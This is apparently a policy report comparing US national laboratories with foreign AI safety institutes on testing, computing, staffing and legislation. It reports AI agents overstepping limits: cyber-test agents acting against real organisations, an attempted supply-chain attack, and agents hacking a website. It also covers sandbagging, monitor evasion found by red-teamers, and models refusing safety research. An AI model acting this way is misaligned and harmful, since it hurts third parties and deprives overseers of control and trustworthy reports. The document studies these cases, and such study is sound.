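Outsiders can count the laboratories' supercomputers more easily than the people who know how to use them for AI safety. Most laboratory staff work for contractors, so the government's statistics on federal employees exclude them. Outsiders therefore cannot use those statistics to learn how many AI specialists leave the laboratories for companies, or how much pay it would take to keep them. Contractors can pay more than federal agencies, but they cannot offer shares in a fast-growing AI company.

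Gil told Congress that the country needs more students who know both a physical science and computing, and that they should be able to spend time at national laboratories. The University of California, which helps to run Los Alamos and Livermore, has put $19 million of its income from managing laboratories into joint AI research, according to LANL's *UC 'AI Science at Scale' summit showcases landmark innovations* (2026). It chose four teams, which work on genomics, quantum materials, geothermal energy and data platforms. None of these subjects is AI safety, but the teams' students will learn skills that safety research also needs, such as training and examining large models.

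The administration's cuts make recruitment harder. At the same hearing, Representative Deborah Ross said that the administration had ended billions of dollars in grants and "fired world-class scientists". Ross, a Democrat criticising a Republican administration, did not say how many of those scientists worked on AI. But researchers who can choose between a company and a laboratory are likely to consider job security.

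Security clearances further limit whom a laboratory can hire. Someone who needs regular access to the most sensitive Restricted Data must hold DOE's Q clearance, which is for US citizens and requires a background investigation that can take months. Many leading AI researchers in the United States come from other countries. MacroPolo, a think tank, studied people with papers at a major AI conference in 2022 and found that 38% of the top researchers at American institutions had taken their first degree in China and 37% in the United States. Some of those who studied in China have since become US citizens, but a laboratory still has far fewer candidates for classified work than a company has for its safety team.

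The rule matters most for nuclear tests and much less for interpretability, which researchers can do on open-weight models without a clearance. A laboratory could also have specialists without clearances develop a method for detecting dangerous knowledge in a model's activations, then have cleared colleagues apply it to nuclear subjects. Someone with a clearance would still have to understand the method well enough to notice when it failed.

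### What auditors have found

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, has found problems that affect this work. In 2018, it added the government's security clearance system to its list of high-risk programmes, partly because of delays. In December 2023, it reported that 15 of 20 agencies had incomplete or inaccurate information in their inventories of AI uses.

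Neither finding is about the quality of the laboratories' safety research. The inventories list how agencies use AI, so even a complete one would mix office chatbots with physics tools and might omit tests of companies' models. To show how much DOE does for AI safety, an audit would have to count the models the laboratories tested, the staff and computer time spent on each, and the recommendations developers followed. GAO could collect these figures even for classified tests, because it can give Congress a classified report and publish a summary.

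## Comparable programmes abroad

Britain tests frontier models within a ministry. South Korea put its testing institute in an existing laboratory, and one of China's state-backed laboratories both builds models and evaluates their risks. Comparing these programmes with the American one helps to distinguish what AI safety research needs from what DOE has. The useful points of comparison are the host institution, access to models, computing power, classified expertise and published results.

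### The UK's AI Security Institute

The UK government founded the AI Safety Institute in November 2023 within the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). Peter Kyle, then the minister in charge, renamed it the AI Security Institute (UK AISI) in February 2025. Kyle (2025) wrote to the chair of a parliamentary committee that the new name better reflected the institute's focus on risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse.

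UK AISI reports more than 100 technical staff and funding of £66 million a year (roughly $85 million), over eight times what Congress allowed the American institute at NIST for fiscal 2024. By March 2026, UK AISI had tested more than 30 of the most advanced models, according to DSIT (2026).

DOE's laboratories rely on contractors partly to avoid federal limits on pay and hiring. UK AISI has recruited from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Oxford while remaining part of the civil service. According to *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026), it has attracted top technical staff even though it pays less than private companies. A government can therefore hire such staff without a contractor, at least in small numbers.

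The institute is less stable than a laboratory with a long contract because it belongs to a ministry. In July 2026, Computer Weekly reported that Andy Burnham's new government had decided to disband DSIT and set up a larger department. Lionel Tarassenko, a member of the House of Lords, warned that the reorganisation would take 12 months, or about three generations of frontier models. At the end of November, the institute's website still listed it as part of DSIT.

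The institute listed Adam Beaumont as interim director in June, but by November it had two directors, named in de Zoete and Burnikell's *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026).

### British access to American models

UK AISI relies on companies' permission to test models before release. The British government has agreements with Anthropic, OpenAI and Cohere that include commitments to work with the institute. UK AISI has a research partnership with Google DeepMind and added one with Microsoft in May 2026. A minister told the House of Lords that the institute was one of only a handful of organisations with early access to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable, according to Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

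No British law requires a company to share a model, and most of the companies are American. In September 2026, the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from the institute until US agencies had finished their own reviews. It wanted American systems to be secure before the companies shared the models with partners, according to Reuters' *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026).

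The administration changed its mind in October, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), which cited the Telegraph. Cavanaugh and Camilleri put the interruption at 17 days. A gap that long could use up much of the time for a pre-release test, since the American process for covered frontier models gives the government at most 30 days.

A DOE laboratory does not depend on a foreign government for access in this way, but its own government can also interrupt that access, as Trump's order to stop working with Anthropic shows.

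### Isambard-AI

UK AISI has priority access to more than £1.5 billion of public computing. This includes Isambard-AI, a supercomputer at the University of Bristol that opened in July 2025 with 5,448 Nvidia chips like those in Los Alamos's Venado.

If the chips sustained 40% of their maximum speed with 16-bit numbers, the machine would do about 2.2×10¹⁸ operations a second. A training run of 10²⁶ operations would take about a year and a half, while repeating the training of Google DeepMind's Gemma Scope autoencoders would take less than eight hours. Like DOE's supercomputers, the machine is far better suited to studying frontier models than to training them.

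Other users besides the institute have strong claims on Isambard-AI. Companies backed by the government's Sovereign AI fund can each receive up to a million hours of processor time, according to the University of Bristol's *Isambard-AI supercomputer powers £500m UK Sovereign AI fund*. A million hours is equivalent to using the whole machine for about a week. The £1.5 billion figure is the value of the computers the institute may use, and doesn't measure how many hours it has used.

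### Links with defence and nuclear laboratories

The institute's best-documented link to secret expertise is in hacking, where it works with the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of Britain's electronic intelligence agency, GCHQ. Beaumont had been GCHQ's chief AI officer. In a written answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a minister said that the institute also works with the wider national security community.

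When the government renamed the institute, it announced a partnership with the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, part of the Ministry of Defence. The laboratory studies protection against chemical and biological weapons at Porton Down, so it could help with dangers that the institute's AI specialists are not trained to judge.

Britain's knowledge of nuclear weapons is held mainly by AWE, a government-owned company that designs and maintains its warheads. Kyle did not include nuclear weapons in his examples of risks when he explained the new name, and UK AISI does not include them in the research areas listed on its website. Both lists give only examples, though, and might omit a classified arrangement with AWE. Britain and the United States have exchanged nuclear weapons information under a treaty since 1958, so British experts could in principle compare findings with NNSA more easily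 than those from most other countries.

### The Zero Energy test

On December 1, 2026, UK AISI published results from its hardest cyber range, a simulated computer network for practising attacks. The institute had built a series of ranges in consultation with the NCSC after Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete an easier one, The Last Ones, in April.

Kimi K3 also attacked The Last Ones, a simulated network. The designers of the new range, Zero Energy, planted no route for the attacker. They considered likely threats when designing the network and had the design reviewed for security, according to *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026). A model had to find and exploit a route without human help.

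OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra solved the range in all 12 runs. GPT-6 Astra solved it in 11, and an unrelated infrastructure problem stopped the twelfth, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed in every run.

GPT-6.2 Astra solved the range in all 12 runs, so its true success rate on this range is probably above 78%. A model with a 78% success rate would have only about a 5% chance of succeeding in all 12 (0.78¹²).

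The test had no planted route, which removes one common objection to simulated attacks, but it covers only one network and three models from one company. UK AISI switched off the models' cyber safeguards, as its *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) explains, so an ordinary customer could not expect the same results.

Constantin (2026) reported in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that the NCSC responded by telling organisations to reassess their resilience. A practical advantage of the British arrangement is that the agency that helped with the ranges also advises the people who defend real networks.

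### When a test escapes its limits

Testing dangerous abilities can cause harm. In August 2026, UK AISI disclosed that AI agents in a routine cyber evaluation had taken sustained action against real people and organisations. The institute had given the agents internet access because a real attacker would have it, and in a small number of runs the agents used that access to go beyond their task. The institute later published an analysis of why Anthropic's Mythos 5 had attempted a supply-chain attack, which targets software or services that other organisations rely on.

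The institute paused its riskiest cyber tests. With the NCSC's help, it tightened control of internet access, began monitoring tests as they ran, and reconsidered how it designed them. It had resumed most of its testing by October 1, according to *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026).

If the agents had been running on an isolated classified network, they could not have reached the public internet. Weapons laboratories have long run such networks. However, an agent without internet access lacks tools that a real attacker would have, so the test may understate the danger.

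### Alignment and interpretability in Britain

UK AISI appears to have a broader public programme on alignment than any DOE laboratory. Its Alignment Project had raised £27 million by February 2026, including money from partners, and chosen 60 projects to fund.

The institute also does its own research, including work on white-box control, which uses a model's internal activations to help detect or prevent bad behaviour. In December 2025, UK AISI published an experiment on ten ways of detecting sandbagging. One team trained some models to underperform on purpose, and another team tried to identify them. The second team could not do so reliably, even with methods that examined the models' activations.

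This work is closer to the central safety question than the published work from Livermore and Argonne, which mostly tests whether interpretability tools work at all. Like Livermore's, however, the result is discouraging because it shows that access to a model's internals does not guarantee that a tester can tell what the model is hiding.

Souly, Kirk and colleagues at the institute also tested whether four models would sabotage AI safety research and found no confirmed case, according to a summary by Nexairi Mentis. An early version of Claude Opus 4.5 and the released Claude Sonnet 4.5 often refused to help with safety research, sometimes because they objected to its direction. These results don't rule out sabotage elsewhere, but the models could not reliably distinguish the test from real use, which makes it less likely that they behaved well only because they were being tested.

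Some tests require access that only AI companies can give. No outsider could have tested the early version of Opus 4.5 without Anthropic's help. UK AISI has also tried to defeat the monitoring systems that AI companies use internally, which a laboratory that only downloads open-weight models cannot do.

Other projects need no permission. In October 2026, the institute reported on open-weight protein models whose developers had removed dangerous material from the training data. The filtering worked and had little effect on the models' other abilities, but further training could sometimes reverse its effect. Livermore's biologists, who study the internal workings of a similar kind of model, could investigate why.

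### Countries that use existing laboratories

Cavanaugh and Camilleri write that ten other countries have set up organisations like UK AISI. Several gave at least part of the work to laboratories they already had, mostly in 2024 and 2025. Governments may have changed the details since, as Britain and the United States have.

**France** announced a national institute for AI evaluation and security, INESIA, in January 2025. It is a network without a separate legal identity. The prime minister's secretariat for defence and national security steers it together with the economy ministry. The founding members were:

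- ANSSI, the national cybersecurity agency
- Inria, the national research institute for computer science
- LNE, the national measurement and testing laboratory
- PEReN, a government office that analyses digital platforms for regulators

The arrangement resembles the American TRAINS taskforce in that existing bodies contribute their own specialists. LNE's expertise is in measurement, which makes it more like NIST than Livermore. The founding members did not include the atomic energy commission (CEA), whose military division designs French warheads. France, like Britain, therefore built its public testing institute outside its nuclear weapons establishment.

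**South Korea** provides the clearest test of putting a safety institute inside a laboratory. Its institute opened in November 2024 within the Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute (ETRI), a government-funded laboratory best known for its work on telephone and mobile networks. ETRI already had engineers, an administration and legal status, so the government did not have to build a new organisation. But ETRI also develops technology for Korean industry, so the safety institute may have to criticise products that colleagues elsewhere in the laboratory want to succeed.

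**Japan**, by contrast, has separated the office that coordinates safety work from the laboratory that has the computers and many of the researchers. Its AI Safety Institute, founded in February 2024, is the coordinating office and is part of the Information-technology Promotion Agency, a government body that also works on cybersecurity. The National Institute of Advanced Industrial Science and Technology (AIST), the country's large public laboratory for applied research, is a partner. AIST had already published guidelines on the quality of machine-learning systems, and it runs ABCI 3.0, a supercomputer with about 6,100 Nvidia processors. The institute's early publications include a guide to red teaming, which helps companies run tests but contains no findings about particular models.

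**Canada** launched its AI Safety Institute in November 2024 within the federal industry department. Its budget is C$50 million over five years, which per year is about a twelfth of UK AISI's. The National Research Council, the government's main research organisation, carries out projects that the government chooses, while CIFAR, a research charity, runs a programme for academics. The government can therefore get its own questions answered without controlling all of the research. The institute has also joined Britain's Alignment Project, a larger programme, as a partner.

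**Germany** has an Institute for AI Safety and Security at the German Aerospace Center (DLR), which mostly studies whether AI systems in aircraft, cars or power networks will work reliably. This work requires realistic tests and knowledge of how machines fail, which the national laboratories also have. It does not require access to an unreleased chatbot, and a good result would not show whether a frontier model could help someone make a weapon. Counting every laboratory with an "AI safety" department would therefore exaggerate how many governments test frontier models.

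Britain has tried to connect these efforts. In April 2026, its technology secretary said Britain would work with France, Germany and Canada on AI security, according to Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026). Britain and Germany issued a joint statement in June. UK AISI has partnered with Inria since 2024.

### The European Commission's laboratory

The Joint Research Centre is the European Commission's scientific service. It studies subjects from farming to nuclear safeguards, and its Centre for Algorithmic Transparency in Seville helps the Commission examine how large online platforms work. It also gives technical advice to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces the European Union's AI Act on general-purpose models.

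The AI Act gives the Commission a legal route to models whose developers would prefer not to share them, which neither the American laboratories nor UK AISI have. The Commission can demand access to a general-purpose model in order to evaluate it, and can appoint independent experts to do the work. Its enforcement powers over such models were due to begin in August 2026. The power to demand access belongs to the Commission, not to the Joint Research Centre, and is meant for checking compliance and investigating serious risks, not for testing every model before release.

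### The Shanghai AI Laboratory

The Shanghai AI Laboratory, founded in 2020 with government support, builds its own language and science models, including the open-weight Intern series. It also publishes evaluations of the risks from AI models in general. One of the broadest, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (July 2025), used two thresholds. Crossing the "yellow line" is an early warning, and crossing the "red line" means the risk is intolerable.

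None of the models crossed a red line. The results for the seven kinds of risk were:

| Risk | Result |
|---|---|
| Hacking | No model crossed the yellow line |
| Uncontrolled AI research by AI | No model crossed the yellow line |
| Persuasion and manipulation | Most models crossed the yellow line |
| Biological and chemical weapons | The laboratory could not rule out that most models had crossed the yellow line |
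| Deception and scheming | Most models stayed below the yellow line, but some reasoning models crossed it |
| Self-replication | Most models stayed below the yellow line, but some reasoning models crossed it |
| Collusion between AI agents | The laboratory studied it in simulated groups of agents |

These results are out of date, and the hacking finding in particular is weak evidence about models like GPT-6.2 Astra. The biological result is more useful as an example of careful reporting, because the laboratory said it needed a more detailed study before it could decide. It also matters who drew the lines, because if no model crosses the yellow line for hacking, the models may be safe or the line may be too high.

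Building models gives the Shanghai researchers full access to at least some of the systems they study. They can examine activations, compare versions from different stages of training, and change the training when a test reveals a problem. The American laboratories can do this only with models they build themselves, such as Chandler.

The combination also creates a conflict of interest. A laboratory that competes to build capable models may be reluctant to publish a result that would delay its own release, and it could train a model to pass the tests it has designed. AI companies have the same problem. State backing does not remove it, because a government that wants a successful national model may share the laboratory's interest in a good result. Outside tests can help, and the openness of many Chinese models makes them easier to run. The British and American institutes have tested several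 of these models without needing an agreement.

### Joint tests by Britain and the United States

The two governments' institutes jointly tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before their release in late 2024. In July 2026, they examined Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI.

Kimi K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench, a hacking test. It did not run code of its choice on the target, the most serious outcome, in any of the 41 tasks, while the strongest models did so in 20 on average. On The Last Ones, a 32-step attack, the strongest American models reached step 28.5 on average, compared with step 17 for Kimi K3. The two best models in earlier tests had completed the attack in six and seven of ten attempts, compared with one for Kimi K3.

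Ten attempts give only a rough estimate of each model's success rate. One success in ten is compatible with a true rate from below 1% to about 45%. But if two models were equally good, chance would produce a gap as large as seven successes to one, in the same direction, only about 1% of the time. The joint test is therefore good evidence that Kimi K3 was worse at this attack than the best model, though it gives little indication of how much worse.

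UK AISI and CAISI published a single, joint set of results from the test. This shows that the two governments can agree on methods and a conclusion, but not whether they would have reached the same conclusion independently.

The scores for GLM-5.2 give a better idea of how closely the institutes' results agree. The model scored 21.4% on ExploitBench in CAISI's own report and 24% in the joint report. The institutes did not explain the difference, which is equivalent to about one task out of 41. A gap that small should not be taken as a disagreement between two governments' reports or as a ranking of two models.

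Larger differences can arise when governments measure different things. UK AISI found that DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 performed at hacking like leading closed models from four to seven months earlier. CAISI estimated a longer gap of eight months for DeepSeek, but it measured overall ability, so both estimates can be right.

Test scores also depend on how much computing power an agent is allowed to use. An agent with more can try more approaches before it has to stop, so a test with a low limit may make a model look weaker than it is. UK AISI warned about this in July, according to MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026). In the joint test, Kimi K3 could use up to 100 million tokens per attempt. If one government allowed 100 million tokens and another only 10 million, their scores would not be comparable even if the tests were otherwise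 identical.

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science began in November 2024 as a network of AI safety institutes and now has members in Europe, Asia, Africa and North America. Members ran a joint test of AI agents in 2025, and the network has since published a list of recommended practices and open questions, according to NIST. They met again in Seoul in July 2026. Common methods would let a small institute rely on a larger one's results, but a flaw in a common method would affect every country that used it.

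### The programmes side by side

The table includes the American laboratories for comparison. The computers listed are available to each country's researchers, but the listed body may not have used them for safety tests.

| Programme | Host | Access to closed models | Public computing | Classified expertise | Published work |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US, DOE laboratories | 17 laboratories, mostly run by contractors | Voluntary, often through CAISSI | El Capitan, Frontier, Aurora | Nuclear weapons | Methods, a small biology trial, interpretability papers |
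| UK, AI Security Institute | Ministry | Voluntary, often before release | Isambard-AI | Hacking; partnership with a defence laboratory | Many tests of named models, alignment research |
| France, INESIA | Network of public bodies | Voluntary, apart from EU powers | Jean Zay | Cybersecurity | Joint tests |
| South Korea, AI Safety Institute | ETRI | Mainly voluntary | National supercomputing centre | Civilian host | Joint tests |
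| Japan, AI Safety Institute | Promotion agency, with AIST as a partner | Voluntary | ABCI 3.0 | Civilian host | Testing guides, joint tests |
| Canada, AI Safety Institute | Industry department, with the National Research Council | Voluntary | Academic systems | Civilian host | Funded research, joint tests |
| Germany, DLR | Aerospace laboratory | Not central to its work | JUPITER | Some defence research | Research on reliable AI |
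| EU, Joint Research Centre | European Commission | The Commission has legal powers | Shared European machines | Nuclear safeguards | Technical advice and studies |
| China, Shanghai AI Laboratory | State-backed laboratory | Full access to its own models | Its own systems | Not public | Models and risk evaluations |

A government does not need to own a network of large laboratories to test unreleased models, publish scores and fund alignment research. UK AISI does all three without one. South Korea started from a laboratory that has no weapons programme, so a weapons laboratory is not necessary either.

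Nine cases cannot show which arrangement works best, because the countries differ in too many other ways. UK AISI started early, has a large budget and works closely with American companies, and any of these could explain its record better than its place in a ministry does. Publications are also a biased measure of success, because they favour institutes that work in the open. Counting them would miss a weapons laboratory that quietly found a serious problem and persuaded the company to fix it.

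## Arguments over who should lead: laboratories, other agencies or companies

Britain tests frontier models without a network of large laboratories, so supporters of DOE's laboratories have to explain why those laboratories should lead in the United States. They argue mainly that the laboratories have access to classified information that companies may not have, have supercomputers and long-serving staff, and don't profit from selling models.

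"Leading" could mean doing the research, testing other people's models, or deciding whether a company may release a model. An institution can be good at one of these jobs but unsuitable for another.

### What laboratory scientists have asked for

In 2023, the laboratories proposed a large AI programme for science, energy and security. Rick Stevens, who directs computing research at Argonne, told senators that only DOE and NNSA could responsibly do AI research with that focus (Taylor, 2023, *DOE labs pitch major AI R&D initiative to Congress*). But he added that DOE was "probably not the right organization to be the lead on monitoring and regulation." This concession carries some weight because he was asking for a programme perhaps several times the size of DOE's $1.8 billion exascale computing project, and a regulatory role would have been another reason to fund it.

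At a Senate hearing that September, Stevens asked for fundamental research on alignment, which Stevens believed nobody yet knew how to do. Stevens also wanted large-scale assessments of AI models' risks. Nextgov's *Energy officials say their agency can lead the federal approach* reports more than 1,000 language models in circulation in the United States and over 100 in China. Stevens said people could not evaluate so many by hand and proposed testing them with supercomputers and other AI systems.

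Whether testing by hand is practical depends on which models need testing. If five experts need two weeks for each model, testing 1,000 models would keep about 200 people busy for a year. If only five companies build frontier models, and each releases four a year, testing those 20 models would take four people. Automated tests are essential for watching the whole field, but a small team could examine the most capable models by hand.

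Three scientists at Los Alamos proposed a more ambitious role in November 2025. In *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI*, Generous, Cook and Pruet (2025) called for an "AI Factory for Defense Science", where AI agents on a large computer would look for new military technologies and threats. The aim is to learn what an adversary could do with AI before the adversary does it.

Their argument for such a large facility is economic. They estimate that a team of human experts might spend a million dollars to develop one promising idea for breaking a code, while AI agents could generate and test a thousand ideas for a few hundred dollars. At $300 per thousand, each idea costs 30 cents, so the agents would be the better investment even if each of their ideas were only a millionth as likely to work as the human team's. The comparison assumes that a computer can cheaply check whether an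 idea works and that the agents keep producing different ones.

Much of the proposal concerns weapons and defence, but some of it is safety research. Generous and colleagues want a computer with no outside connections for studying "rogue" AI, meaning AI that has escaped human control, in realistic conditions. They also want trained teams ready to respond to an escape. They describe the monitoring as a complement to the companies' own work.

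DeBardeleben (2026), in *When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce*, takes a narrower view of what the laboratories can offer. DeBardeleben, who also works at Los Alamos, argues that if AI did nearly all computer-based research better and more cheaply than people, the limits on science would be measurements, trustworthy evidence, decisions about what to study, and institutions that can take responsibility for those decisions. A laboratory would have no special advantage in work that needs only computers and public information, but would keep one in work that depends on classified data, controlled materials or unusual instruments.

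DeBardeleben also gives a reason to doubt that more computing always produces more ideas. In one experiment, an AI system built a network of scientific concepts over as many as 2,000 rounds. After a few hundred rounds, its new concepts stopped getting further from the starting point, although it kept finding new connections between them. An AI factory could have the same problem.

DeBardeleben's argument, applied to AI safety, supports having the laboratories lead on nuclear tests and laboratory bench trials, but not on interpretability research on open-weight models.

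One objection is that very capable AI would also make checking easier. DeBardeleben replies that reasoning cannot replace a measurement nobody has made, and that AI systems cannot be accountable in the way institutions are.

### Secret knowledge

Laboratories know things about nuclear weapons that the law bars companies from knowing. Daniel Poneman, a former deputy secretary of energy, adds that DOE is also good at keeping other people's secrets. His *Putting the [Department of] Energy into AI, and Vice Versa* gives the example of Idaho National Laboratory, which helps several competing companies develop nuclear reactors. Separate teams work with each company under strict confidentiality agreements. A laboratory could test rival AI models in the same way.

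The laboratories' secret knowledge is a weaker reason for them to lead on work outside nuclear weapons. For example, knowing how a bomb works does not help anyone find out whether a language model is deceiving its users.

Even Poneman, who wants DOE to have a vital role, rejects a simple comparison with the Manhattan Project, because private companies now have most of the investment and intellectual property. The government owned the bomb programme in 1943 and decided who could see it, whereas in 2026 even a laboratory with all the relevant secrets has to ask a company for access to its model.

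### Computers and long-serving staff

Most interpretability studies do not need a supercomputer. The laboratories' machines would be more useful for Stevens's plan to test a thousand models automatically, or for simulating a power grid while an agent attacks it.

Long contracts may be less effective at keeping people who can run large AI systems than at keeping weapons designers, whose skills few other employers need. According to Taylor, a DOE advisory committee warned in 2023 that uncertainty about what would follow the exascale project was causing "much anxiety" among the project's staff, and that many might leave for private companies. These staff were among the people most useful for AI research.

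### Independence from sales

The best reason to have DOE's laboratories test AI models, even when a company's own staff know more about AI, is that the laboratories do not sell chatbots and can report that a model is dangerous without losing sales.

But the laboratories are also customers and partners of the companies they would be testing. Los Alamos runs OpenAI's models, Livermore arranged for its whole staff to use Claude, and AMD is investing in a machine at Oak Ridge. A laboratory whose scientists rely on a model every day might hesitate to publish a finding that embarrasses its supplier. There is no public evidence that this has happened, but the laboratories took part in the 1,000 Scientist AI Jam Session under rules that let the companies veto publication of results about named models.

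DOE itself promotes AI through the Genesis Mission. The Atomic Energy Commission had a similar conflict because it both promoted nuclear power and regulated its safety. Congress split the commission in 1974, giving regulation to the new Nuclear Regulatory Commission and the research and weapons work to an agency that became part of DOE three years later.

This precedent supports Stevens's view that DOE should do research and leave regulation to others. But it does not clearly support the Commerce Department, whose job is to promote American business.

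Laboratories may also have a reason to exaggerate the dangers of AI. Generous and colleagues argue that AI threatens national security and that the response should include a large new facility of the kind their own laboratory could host. Their warning may still be right, but it deserves the same caution as a company's assurance that its model is safe.

### The case for the companies

Some of the best evidence for leaving the research to companies comes from the laboratories' own complaints. Generous and colleagues write that neither the laboratories nor the rest of the defence establishment works on a large enough scale to avoid being surprised by AI. They blame a lack of computing infrastructure and slow procurement for the government's limited use of the most powerful models. They want a new organisation within the laboratories, protected from older rules and habits, to try new ways of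 working.

Poneman makes a similar point about hardware. DOE has traditionally developed its supercomputers in six-year cycles, while Nvidia and AMD plan to release new AI chips every year. A machine that takes six years to develop could start operating with chips several generations old, unless DOE changes how it buys them.

Companies can offer more pay and a share in the business, and they have the engineers who built the models. They can study a model during training and correct the problems they find. An outside tester usually sees the model near the end, when the developer has already spent most of the money and has a release date in mind. If the model is closed, only the developer can correct the faults the tester finds.

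These advantages are probably decisive for alignment research on the newest models. A laboratory could match some of them if a company gave it a model's parameters, but it would still know less than the model's designers about how the model came to behave as it does.

### Conflicts of interest and uneven disclosure

A company that finds a serious danger in its own model may have to choose between delaying a profitable release and accepting the risk. "No industry gets to police itself, and AI shouldn't be the exception," Representative Sara Jacobs, a California Democrat, said in her office's *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026).

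Three events in the autumn of 2026 gave critics examples. In *Congress goes quiet as AI safety concerns mount*, Irwin (2026) described a Reuters report that OpenAI's agents had hacked into a German website in May and turned it into a message board for one another. Company officials had known about the hack for weeks and had not disclosed it.

In October, OpenAI fired three safety researchers. *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reports that one of them said they had lost their jobs for putting safety ahead of the company's near-term interests. OpenAI told the Associated Press that the three had broken its rules on sensitive information and that the decision was not about safety. Outsiders cannot easily tell who is right, which is a problem with relying on a company's internal safety team.

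In the third event, Politico published a draft federal AI bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. Anthropic has long presented itself as the company most concerned with safety. Hashim (2026) argued in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that the draft was weaker than a bill already before Congress and could make it legally harder to stop the release of a dangerous model. This is one journalist's reading, though Hashim notes that many safety advocates also criticised the draft.

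Companies do publish results that make them look bad, as OpenAI did when it reported how often GPT-5.6 Sol exceeded its authority. The major developers have also disclosed far more about named models in their system cards than DOE's laboratories have, so it would be wrong to describe companies as secretive and laboratories as open. But a company decides which tests to run, which results to include in its reports and when to publish them, and readers cannot know what it left out.

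### Independent evaluators

Non-profit evaluators are a third possibility. They do not sell frontier models, and they can hire AI specialists without federal pay rules or security clearances. In October 2026 METR, one such evaluator, published *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems*. Researchers from METR and Redwood Research, another non-profit, spent three weeks testing the system OpenAI uses to monitor its internal AI agents. They found several ways for an agent to avoid detection, and OpenAI has since extended its monitoring.

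This is better evidence of independence than a legal form or a mission statement, because the evaluators published findings that embarrassed the company that had given them access. The findings also concerned the company's internal systems, which no one could have tested by downloading an open-weight model.

But METR could do the work only because OpenAI agreed. According to the Associated Press, one of the fired researchers said they were told the problem was how they communicated with METR. OpenAI disputes the researchers' account, but employees who hear it may become more careful about what they tell evaluators. A non-profit also cannot check answers on nuclear topics unless its staff have security clearances and a secure place to work.

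Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has called for independent evaluators to work inside AI companies, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows*. Adam Schiff, a Democratic senator from California, welcomed the idea in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026) but wanted a law to require it of every company. He compared voluntary arrangements with Congress's failure to regulate social media.

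Others want a market for independent verification. Andrew Freedman, who runs Fathom, argued in a statement on Capitol Releases that technology moves too fast for fixed rules. He wants independent verifiers to compete and be accountable for real-world outcomes, which would give them a reason to improve their tests.

A company that chooses its own verifier may prefer the one that is easiest to satisfy. Verifiers would also have very few customers. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) puts the number of frontier developers at roughly five. If five verifiers each served one developer, a verifier that offended its customer would lose all its income from frontier developers. A government could reduce the problem by assigning verifiers to companies and paying the verifiers from a common fund.

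The institute suggests that because there are so few developers, government testing could be faster and more independent than building a private testing industry from nothing. But it warns that requiring government testing is only as effective as the agency's ability to keep up with new releases.

The White House has meanwhile moved towards private auditors. Its Super Intelligence Force, a task force under Jay Clayton, gave frontier developers until December 31, 2026 to hire external safety auditors, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). If developers choose and pay their auditors, the auditors will have the conflict of interest described above.

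### Bills that would give DOE the job

Two Senate bills would have given DOE a large role, in very different ways. The *Department of Energy AI Act* (S. 4664), which Joe Manchin and Lisa Murkowski introduced in 2024, would have created at least eight AI research centers at national laboratories and had DOE hire and train at least 500 researchers. It also included alignment research and a programme for DOE to evaluate and reduce AI risks. The initial list of risks included revealing classified information, helping to make nuclear weapons, deceiving operators and acting against human intentions.

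The bill came close to what Stevens had asked for, because it paired AI for science with safety research and did not make DOE a regulator. It directed DOE to seek partnerships with companies, but its risk programme did not require companies to hand over their models. A Senate committee sent an amended version to the full Senate in November 2024, and the bill lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2025. According to Aipolis' *A Framework for Federal AI Policy*, none of the more than 150 AI bills in that Congress became law.

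Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, or S. 2938, that September. It would work as follows:

1. DOE sets up an evaluation programme within 90 days. It offers classified tests and has red teams attack each model at least as skilfully as real attackers would.
2. Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations have to take part. If DOE asks, they must hand over a model's code, training data and parameters.
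3. DOE gives each developer a report on the risks it found.
4. A developer that refuses to take part may not release its model, and faces a fine of at least $1 million a day.
5. Within 360 days, DOE recommends a permanent system of federal oversight to Congress, and it updates the plan every year. The programme ends after seven years unless Congress renews it.

The second step would remove the laboratories' biggest obstacle, their lack of access to the models. But the bill requires developers to take part in the tests but not to pass them, so a company could release a model the day after receiving an alarming report on it.

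Chemical Facility Security News' *Review* (2025) called the bill a de facto regulatory scheme certain to grow into active regulation. The prediction is reasonable, because DOE would have to propose standards and licensing rules, and even options such as nationalisation if artificial superintelligence seemed likely. DOE would get no new money for this work.

The bill's threshold of 10²⁶ operations is a more practical flaw. Anthropic trained most of its 2026 Claude models with fewer operations, so the bill would have missed some of the most capable models in the world. The Secretary of Energy could propose another definition, but it would take effect only if Congress approved it by resolution. The original version of the FRONTIER Act, a House bill, uses the same threshold, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office.

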